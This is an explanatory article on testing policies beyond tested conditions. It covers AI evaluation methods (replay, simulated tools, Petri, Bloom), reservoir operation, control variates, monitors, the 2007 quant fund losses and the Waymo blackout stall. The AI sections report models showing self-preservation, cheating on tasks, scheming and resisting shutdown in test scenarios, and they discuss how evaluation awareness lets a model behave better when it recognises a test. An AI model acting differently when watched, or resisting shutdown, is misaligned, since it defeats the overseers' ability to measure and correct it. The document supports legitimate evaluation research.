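OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases.

### When the new model acts differently

An agent's task can involve hundreds of tool calls, so a test that stops after one response leaves out most of it. Suppose a user asked an agent to repair a program, and the old model opened one file, changed a line and ran the program's tests. The tester can return the recorded contents if the new model opens the same file first, but the log doesn't contain the result of opening another file or deleting a folder. Tool results depend on the agent's actions, so they fail the exogeneity condition for replay. Once the new model takes an action that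 isn't in the log, the tester has to simulate the tool results and the user's later replies.

Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 coding sessions between OpenAI employees and GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 continue them. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only versions of network services.

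To check realism, another model acted as a judge and tried to tell a real continuation of a session from a simulated one. The judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still tell the continuations apart. A realistic result can also be wrong, for example if the simulator reports that a broken program has passed its tests.

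When GPT-5.4 continued its own coding sessions, its rates of unwanted behaviour were similar to those in the real sessions. The study gives no observed rates for GPT-5.5 to compare with the forecasts. Williams and colleagues note that the original session is less useful to the simulator when the new model acts very differently from the original one. Replay had the same weakness in the video-streaming study.

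### Scenarios written by other models

Tests can also be generated without a recorded session. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces an open-source tool for doing this. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation and what to look for. An auditor model then plays the user and invents the tools and their results as the tested model responds. If an approach doesn't work, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another. A judge model scores the transcripts on behaviors such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse.

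The first published run tested 14 models on 111 seeds with five auditors, producing 555 transcripts per model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds and two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, tests one behaviour in more depth. A model writes many scenarios from a description of the behaviour, another model runs them, and a judge gives a score of up to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Anthropic published results for four behaviours in 16 models, with 100 scenarios for each behaviour, repeated three times. Claude Opus 4.1 scored at least 7 for self-preservation in 85% of scenarios, compared with 10% for Claude Opus 4.5.

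Neither figure estimates how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the scenarios are designed to provoke it. Rankings of models are probably more reliable than the rates. In a Bloom study of models' bias towards themselves, changing the conversation length or the number of examples changed the rates, but the order of the four models stayed mostly the same.

Anthropic also tested Bloom on planted faults, by instructing models to show ten unusual behaviours. Bloom distinguished nine of these models from the ordinary version, and in the tenth case the ordinary model showed the behaviour about as often. Faults that a model acquires in training may be harder to find than ones it has instructions to show. Bloom's results also depend on which model judges the transcripts. On 40 transcripts that people had scored, the best of 11 judge models had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human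 scores, and the worst had 0.23. Picking the best judge on so few transcripts slightly inflates the 0.86.

Recorded and generated tests can give similar rankings. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had 15 models continue 10,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour. Alternatively, they suggest, common faults such as making things up may largely determine Petri's overall scores. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about the rare, serious failures that Petri's scenarios are meant to find.

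### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the sessions it takes to be real and in 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of test scenarios but also mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests, the test gives a rate of

0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.85%

while the rate in real use is 3.8%. Running more scenarios of the same kind would not reduce this bias. It isn't only a theoretical concern, since Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

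Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each session was a test. They also checked how often the tested model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test, and how often it included metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight:

| Sessions | Classified as a test when asked | Alignment test mentioned in reasoning | Metagaming in reasoning |
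|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Recorded conversations continued by the model | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Written tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Recorded conversations were therefore almost as hard to recognise as real ones. The results for written tests are less clear. The copy often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. It classified every SWE-bench session as a test, but the tested model's reasoning included metagaming in only 29% of them, so a model can identify a test when asked yet show no sign of it while working. The 26.8% also comes mostly from one set of scenarios about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 44%. The rate was below 5% in most of the other sets on scheming.

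A generated scenario can look artificial because of its task or because of its surroundings, such as implausible tool results. At the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They summarised tasks from their own sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran those tasks in a modified version of Petri. When models were shown one real and one simulated session, the best model identified the simulated one only 62% of the time. But when the simulated task gave the agent a chance to sabotage AI safety research, models judged it more test-like than real sessions, so more realistic tools can solve only part of the problem for these scenarios.

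Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases when it ran without extended reasoning, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7%. The researchers warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, so the result is limited evidence of safety.

These counts are harder to interpret because the auditor can go back and start a new branch of the conversation. If a model mentions a test in two branches and the auditor abandons both for a third in which it doesn't, awareness is 0% in the last branch and 67% on average. Souly and colleagues record both measures, as well as whether the model mentioned a test in any branch.

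Making scenarios more realistic has had mixed effects on behaviour. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Across 50 coding audits, a judge mistook the audit for the real session in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating on the tasks didn't change significantly. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge still picked out the audit in about 80% of comparisons after the researchers also rewrote the scenario.

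A more realistic scenario may also lower the rate of misbehaviour only because the model doesn't notice the chance to misbehave. The changes in Petri 2.0 reduced stated evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several models also took less initiative, and Anthropic thinks this is probably because they missed opportunities that the new scenarios had made less obvious.

Models can also mistake real use for a test. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, was more likely to classify real conversations as tests if they contained harmful requests. If a model is just as likely to suspect a test when it receives harmful requests in real use, its caution in the test may be representative. The bias arises when the same task makes the model more suspicious in one setting than in the other.

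A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more stated awareness of testing than in earlier models, and finds that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an add-on to Petri, reduces the differences between testing and deployment by running the model in its deployment software, with its real instructions and tools.

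### New tools, longer tasks and wider permissions

Past traffic can't show how people will use a tool that didn't exist. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 ordinary sessions, but in 500 of every 100,000 sessions that use a new tool. Recorded conversations give a forecast of 10. If a tenth of sessions use the tool after release, the overall rate is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 500 = 59

per 100,000. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method can cope with sudden changes in what models are able to do.

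WildChat gives some idea of the possible error, because its conversations are two to three years old and rarely involve agents. Across GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most relevant to agents than for the others. A few extreme misses probably explain much of that gap, since Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error factor of only 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six.

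Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is 2% over 20 steps and 39% over 500. Steps in a real task aren't independent, because an early mistake can lead to situations that no recorded session contains. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but their main study used chat conversations rather than long agent tasks.

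The same decision can have different consequences when an agent has wider permissions. If an agent can only draft emails, a person can delete the bad ones, but an agent that can also send them could cause harm before anyone reads them. A tester can add the permission to a recorded session and simulate the consequences, but the requests will still come from people who knew the agent couldn't send emails.

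Generated scenarios can include tools and permissions that nobody has used yet. But as Souly and colleagues point out, an unfamiliar, high-stakes task may make the agent suspect that it is being tested. A developer could check a forecasting method on a past change. For example, the developer could take only conversations from before web browsing was introduced, add a simulated browser, and compare the forecast with what happened after the real launch. Each past launch would provide only one such test.

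## Deciding on deployment and monitoring for untested conditions

Deciding whether to use a policy means weighing its gains in tested conditions against its possible losses in untested ones. Suppose a new release rule saves a town 1 million a year in tested conditions, but costs 20 million more than the old rule in any year with conditions outside the tests. The new rule is better on average if the chance of such a year is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Tests can measure the saving, but not that chance. Adding a safeguard is often easier than proving that untested conditions are rare, and one that cuts the extra loss to 5 million raises the break-even chance to 1/6, or about 17%.

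### What a test report should state

The decision-maker also needs to know what the tests covered. For the invented reservoir, a test report might include these entries:

| Entry | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Data periods | fitted on 1960–2009, settings chosen on 2010–2014, one final test on 2015–2019 | a test on reused data is too favourable |
| Policies tried | 40 release rules, 31 of them abandoned early | a longer search adds more luck to the winner's score |
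| Generator and simulator | normally distributed inflows with a constant mean; capacity of 100 from a 2005 survey | a wrong assumption affects every scenario |
| Conditions never tested | inflow above 110, storage below 15, capacity below 80, a jammed gate, late forecasts | the results don't apply there |
| Failures found | the town floods when storage and inflow add up to more than 150 | the operator can watch for these conditions |
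| Measure used to choose | expected cost with equal weights, agreed in advance; maximum regret favours another rule | a different measure may reverse the choice |

The untested conditions are the hardest entry to write because testers cannot list conditions they have not thought of. They can at least give the range of every input and name the parts that always work in the simulator, such as the gates. But ranges alone can mislead, because an ensemble may include storage of 95 in one scenario and inflow of 105 in another without combining them.

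### Correcting simulation with a few real runs

Real runs are expensive, so a developer often has only a few of them and many simulated ones. The method of control variates combines the two. The tester runs n scenarios both in reality, with results F, and in the simulator, with results G. The tester then runs k more scenarios in the simulator only, with results G′. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, estimate the average real result as

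μ̂ = mean(F) + β [mean(G′) − mean(G)]

Suppose a car brakes from a fixed speed in 100 scenarios, each run both in reality and in simulation. Its average stopping distance is 42 metres in reality and 40 metres in simulation. Over 100,000 other simulated scenarios, the average is 41 metres, so the 100 paired scenarios were slightly easier than usual. With β = 0.8, the estimated real average is 42 + 0.8 × (41 − 40) = 42.8 metres. The simulator's distances are about 2 metres too short, but this constant error cancels because it affects both simulated averages.

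With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

[1 − ρ² k/(k + n)] × Var(F)/n

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results in the paired runs. For ρ = 0.8 and nearly unlimited simulation, the bracket is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The variance falls to 36% of its former value, as if the tester had made 100/0.36 ≈ 278 real runs. If real stopping distances have a standard deviation of 5 metres, the standard error falls from 0.5 to 0.3 metres. With only 100 extra simulated runs, the 100 pairs would be worth about 147 real runs. No amount of simulation can take them past 278 unless the correlation rises.

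In a driving test, Luo and colleagues paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated versions and added 781 simulated drives. Using the simulations cut the variance of the estimated average closest distance to another vehicle by 83%. Matching that without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. The correlation between the real and simulated results was above 0.9, probably in part because the simulator reconstructed the scenes from the real drives.

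For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and simulation hardly helped. Training a small model to predict real results from simulated ones raised the correlation to 0.62 but used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%. The paper states that matching this improvement without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so about 6% more should be enough.

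In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) use a similar estimator with β fixed at 1. If real and simulated results have the same spread, nearly unlimited simulation multiplies the estimate's variance by 2(1 − ρ), so simulation helps only when the correlation ρ is above 0.5. They tested robot arms that pick up and place household objects, using 60 paired trials at a time. Simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% at a correlation of 0.72 and by over 20% at 0.59, but did not reduce it at −0.05.

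At a correlation of 0.72, the control-variate formula would suggest a saving of nearly half. The actual saving was smaller, partly because the method's confidence intervals must be valid even for small samples. Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from ordinary control variates could become less reliable with more simulated runs. Their own guarantee assumes that the real and the extra simulated objects come from the same distribution. The extra objects came from a separate digital library, so the guarantee holds only if that library is representative of the real objects.

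*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) applies the idea to a learning algorithm's value estimates. The method resets the simulator to each recorded real state and repeats the recorded action, so every real step has a simulated counterpart. This works only if the simulator can start from any recorded state.

All these corrections depend on pairs collected under the old conditions. Suppose the 100 braking pairs come from dry roads, and the tester then simulates icy ones. Ice adds 30 metres to the real stopping distance but only 10 to the simulated one. With β = 0.8, the estimate rises by 0.8 × 10 = 8 metres, to 50.8, while the true average is about 73. The formula still gives a standard error of 0.3 metres. Even if the simulator added the correct 30 metres, the estimate would rise by only 24, because the tester chose β to reduce noise on dry roads. The tester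 needs some paired runs on ice to find either error.

Control variates also estimate averages, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, and so provide little information about rare failures. If none of the 100 real runs ends in a crash, the tester can't estimate the correlation between real and simulated crashes. The real runs then support only an upper limit of about 3% on the crash rate.

### Shadow running and limited release

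In shadow running, the policy receives live observations and computes its actions, but the existing operator stays in control. This can uncover practical faults, such as a gauge that reports in the wrong units or a forecast that arrives after the decision. The inputs are also new, so the developer can't have tuned the policy on them.

In a shadow run, the policy's actions still don't affect what it observes, so the run would not have revealed the flood in the earlier three-month replay. To find it, the tester would have to calculate at each step the storage that the policy's own actions would have produced, which turns the shadow run into a replay with live inputs. A year of shadow running also has only a 1% chance of including a 100-year flood.

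A limited release lets the policy act on a small scale, such as on a few streets or with a small amount of capital. The policy's actions then affect what it observes next. If the developer randomly assigns cases to the old and new policies, the developer can also compare them fairly.

Small releases can miss problems that grow with scale. A larger order may move the price enough to turn a profit into a loss, and a support team that can help ten cars may fall behind with a thousand. Expanding a release is therefore a change in conditions, even if the policy and the streets stay the same. The developer can expand in stages and measure trading costs or waiting times at each one, but waiting times can stay short until the team is close to its limit.

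### Monitors and false alarms

After deployment, a monitor can compare current inputs with the tested range. Checking each input separately isn't enough. Suppose the tests covered March and April inflows up to 2 standard deviations either side of average, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two months. A very wet March followed by a very dry April would pass two separate checks. A distance that takes account of the correlation is

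d² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂)/(1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two months' deviations from average. It is 5 when both months are 2 standard deviations above average, and 20 when one is 2 above and the other 2 below. If inflows are normally distributed, about 8% of years have a distance above 5, but only one in 22,000 has a distance above 20.

An input monitor can't detect a change in how the system responds. To detect one, the operator has to compare predicted storage with measured storage. In the silted reservoir, the predictions and measurements may agree until the month of the flood, so a new survey of the basin would find the problem earlier.

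Monitors for gradual changes have to balance fast detection against false alarms. Suppose annual inflows are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, and the mean then falls by 20%. An alarm triggered by any year as dry as the driest 5% under the old conditions gives one false alarm every 20 years on average and takes about 6 years to detect the fall. If the threshold is the driest 1%, false alarms average one a century, but detection takes about 21 years.

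Adding up shortfalls works better. Let q be the year's inflow as a fraction of the old mean, and let

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + 0.9 − qₜ)

An alarm that triggers when C reaches 1.12 also gives about one false alarm a century, but it detects the fall after about 10 years on average. Detection can't be much faster at that false-alarm rate, because the fall is smaller than the normal year-to-year variation.

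### When to re-optimise the rule at Oroville

An alarm can prompt the operator to fit a new policy. *Continuous re-optimization of reservoir policies as an adaptation to climate change* instead re-fits reservoir rules at a fixed frequency, and finds that this supplies water more reliably than the simulated historical policy. But with a fixed schedule, the operator may re-fit the rules late after a sudden change, or when nothing has changed.

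Sunkara, Herman and Giuliani (2026), in *Adaptation Triggers and Indicator Interpretability for Dynamic Reoptimization of Reservoir Control Policies*, use a lower-level policy to set releases from California's Oroville Reservoir and a higher-level policy to decide when to re-fit it. The lower-level policy bases releases on storage, the day of the year and a five-day inflow forecast. The higher-level policy consists of thresholds for indicators of long-term climate and demand and of the reservoir's recent performance. When the indicators cross these thresholds, an optimiser re-fits the lower-level policy.

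The researchers optimised both levels together on one set of climate projections and tested them on another. The adaptive policies matched or outperformed the historical benchmark, and also performed well in the test projections. The main triggers were demand, flood costs and average annual flow, measured over different timescales. Flood costs are a late trigger because they rise only after a flood has done damage. Both sets of projections came from the same ensemble, so the test gives little evidence of how the policies would perform under changes that the climate models don't represent.

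Testing a trigger requires scenarios with a realistic order of events as well as a realistic range of conditions, as Herman and colleagues note of adaptive plans in general. They also note that operators can reverse a change in operating rules, but usually not the construction of new infrastructure. A false alarm is therefore less serious if it leads to a new release rule than if it leads to a new dam.

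A re-fitted rule is a new policy, so the old test results don't cover it. If the operator re-fits the rule using only the eight years since a change, the standard error of average inflow is 30%/√8, or about 11%, compared with 3.9% for the full 60-year record. Using the full record would reduce this error but include data from before the change.

### Fallback controllers

When there is no time to fit a new policy, a fallback controller can take over. This might be the old release rule, a routine that makes a car pull over, or an instruction to reduce a fund's positions. The tester has to check that the fallback works from the states in which it would take over.

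In the three-month replay, the fitted rule leaves 97.2 units in storage at the start of the third month. If the old operator takes over then and 70 units arrive, at least 67.2 must pass the town. Taking over a month earlier and releasing 50 units, the safe maximum, would leave 84 in storage, so 54 would still have to pass the town in the third month. To prevent the flood, the operator would have to take over in the first month. An input monitor would not have triggered a takeover then, because all three inflows were well within the recorded range.

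A fallback may also fail if many systems use it at once, as happened with quantitative funds in 2007 and driverless taxis in 2025.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several quantitative equity funds suffered record losses. These funds use computer models to buy some shares and bet against others, so that market-wide movements largely cancel out. Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. This strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better, repeating this each day.

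The simulated strategy lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August, then gained 5.92% on the 10th. The three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. A fund with $100 of long positions and $100 of short positions for every $25 of capital would have lost four times as much, or about 27%.

Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps because of losses in credit markets. Its trades moved prices against funds with similar positions. Those funds then cut their positions to limit risk, which caused further losses. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used transaction records and found signs that the selling had begun in July. They also found that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing capital on 8 August, which made prices more sensitive. They call their explanations tentative because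 all their evidence is indirect.

Little is known about how the funds had tested their strategies. The investment firm AQR, which lost money that week, wrote in a 2007 paper quoted by Time that the risk of very large moves had always affected the size of its bets. Khandani and Lo quote the analyst Rothman, who concluded that most risk models had understated the danger because nobody had calibrated them for quantitative funds spreading losses to one another. His conclusion is about risk models in general and doesn't establish what any particular fund had simulated.

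Replaying an earlier crisis would probably not have revealed the problem. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when forced sales badly hurt bond-trading funds such as Long-Term Capital Management. By 2007, much more money was following similar share-trading strategies. The simulated strategy's average daily return before trading costs had also fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13%, which gave funds a reason to borrow more. A replay of recorded prices holds other funds' trades fixed, even if the tester adds the price impact of the fund's own orders.

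A test that simulated several funds together could have contained this kind of failure. Suppose ten funds each hold 100 units of the same positions with 25 units of capital, a leverage of 4, and selling 100 units lowers the positions' value by 1%. If one fund sells everything, each of the others loses 1 unit of capital and has to sell 3 units to return to a leverage of 4. Those 27 units lower the value by another 0.27%, which leads to more sales. If each round is 27% of the size of the last, the total fall is

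1% / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 1.4%

With a leverage of 8, each round is 63% of the last, so the total fall is 2.7% and each remaining fund loses about 22% of its capital. Above a leverage of about 12, each round is larger than the one before. No fund knew how many others held similar positions or how much they had borrowed, but a tester could have tried a range of values for both. This would have shown which combinations were dangerous, but not when a crisis would come.

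Monitoring the overall market would have given little warning. According to AQR's *The August of our Discontent* (2017), the S&P 500 index was flat or slightly up while the quantitative strategies fell. AQR has since developed monitors for signs of forced selling, such as two strategies moving together when they normally move in opposite directions. AQR finds these monitors better at recognising a sell-off in progress than at predicting one.

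Reducing positions, the usual fallback, made the losses worse for funds as a group and could also be costly for each fund. Without extra leverage, an investor who held the simulated strategy all week would have lost 0.43%, while one who sold everything on the evening of 9 August would have missed the rebound and lost 6.35%. But a heavily indebted fund that held its positions might have failed before the rebound.

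### Waymo cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

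Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of a power outage. The outage also caused a surge of requests and a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and sent the cars back to their depots in waves.

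Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment and says they worked in smaller outages. Its software was therefore designed for dark signals and had already been used at them on real roads. Waymo's account doesn't describe its earlier simulation tests, so it is unknown whether the company had simulated an outage of this size.

A single dark signal was a familiar condition, but this time many cars reached dark signals at once, so each had to wait longer for an answer. Suppose a support team can answer 10 requests a minute. The team can keep up with a small outage that produces 5 requests a minute, but if a large one produces 15, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 30 minutes to reach the front.

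A simulation could produce this delay if it included the whole fleet and the process that answers the cars' requests for help. Even a million simulations of one car at one dark signal would miss it if every request got an immediate answer. The tester could use data from smaller outages to estimate how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes, then increase the number of dark signals in the simulation until the waits became unacceptable. The result would still be uncertain, because traffic jams slow the cars down but may also lead to more requests.

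Monitoring waiting times could also have given an early warning. In the example, the wait reaches 2 minutes only 4 minutes after the surge begins. Pausing new rides at that point would limit the backlog, although cars already on the street would still need answers.

Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars more information about regional outages, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The update should reduce requests, but the outage information may be late or wrong, for example when power returns to one street before the next. Tests of the update would need to include such cases, along with outages larger than the one in December.
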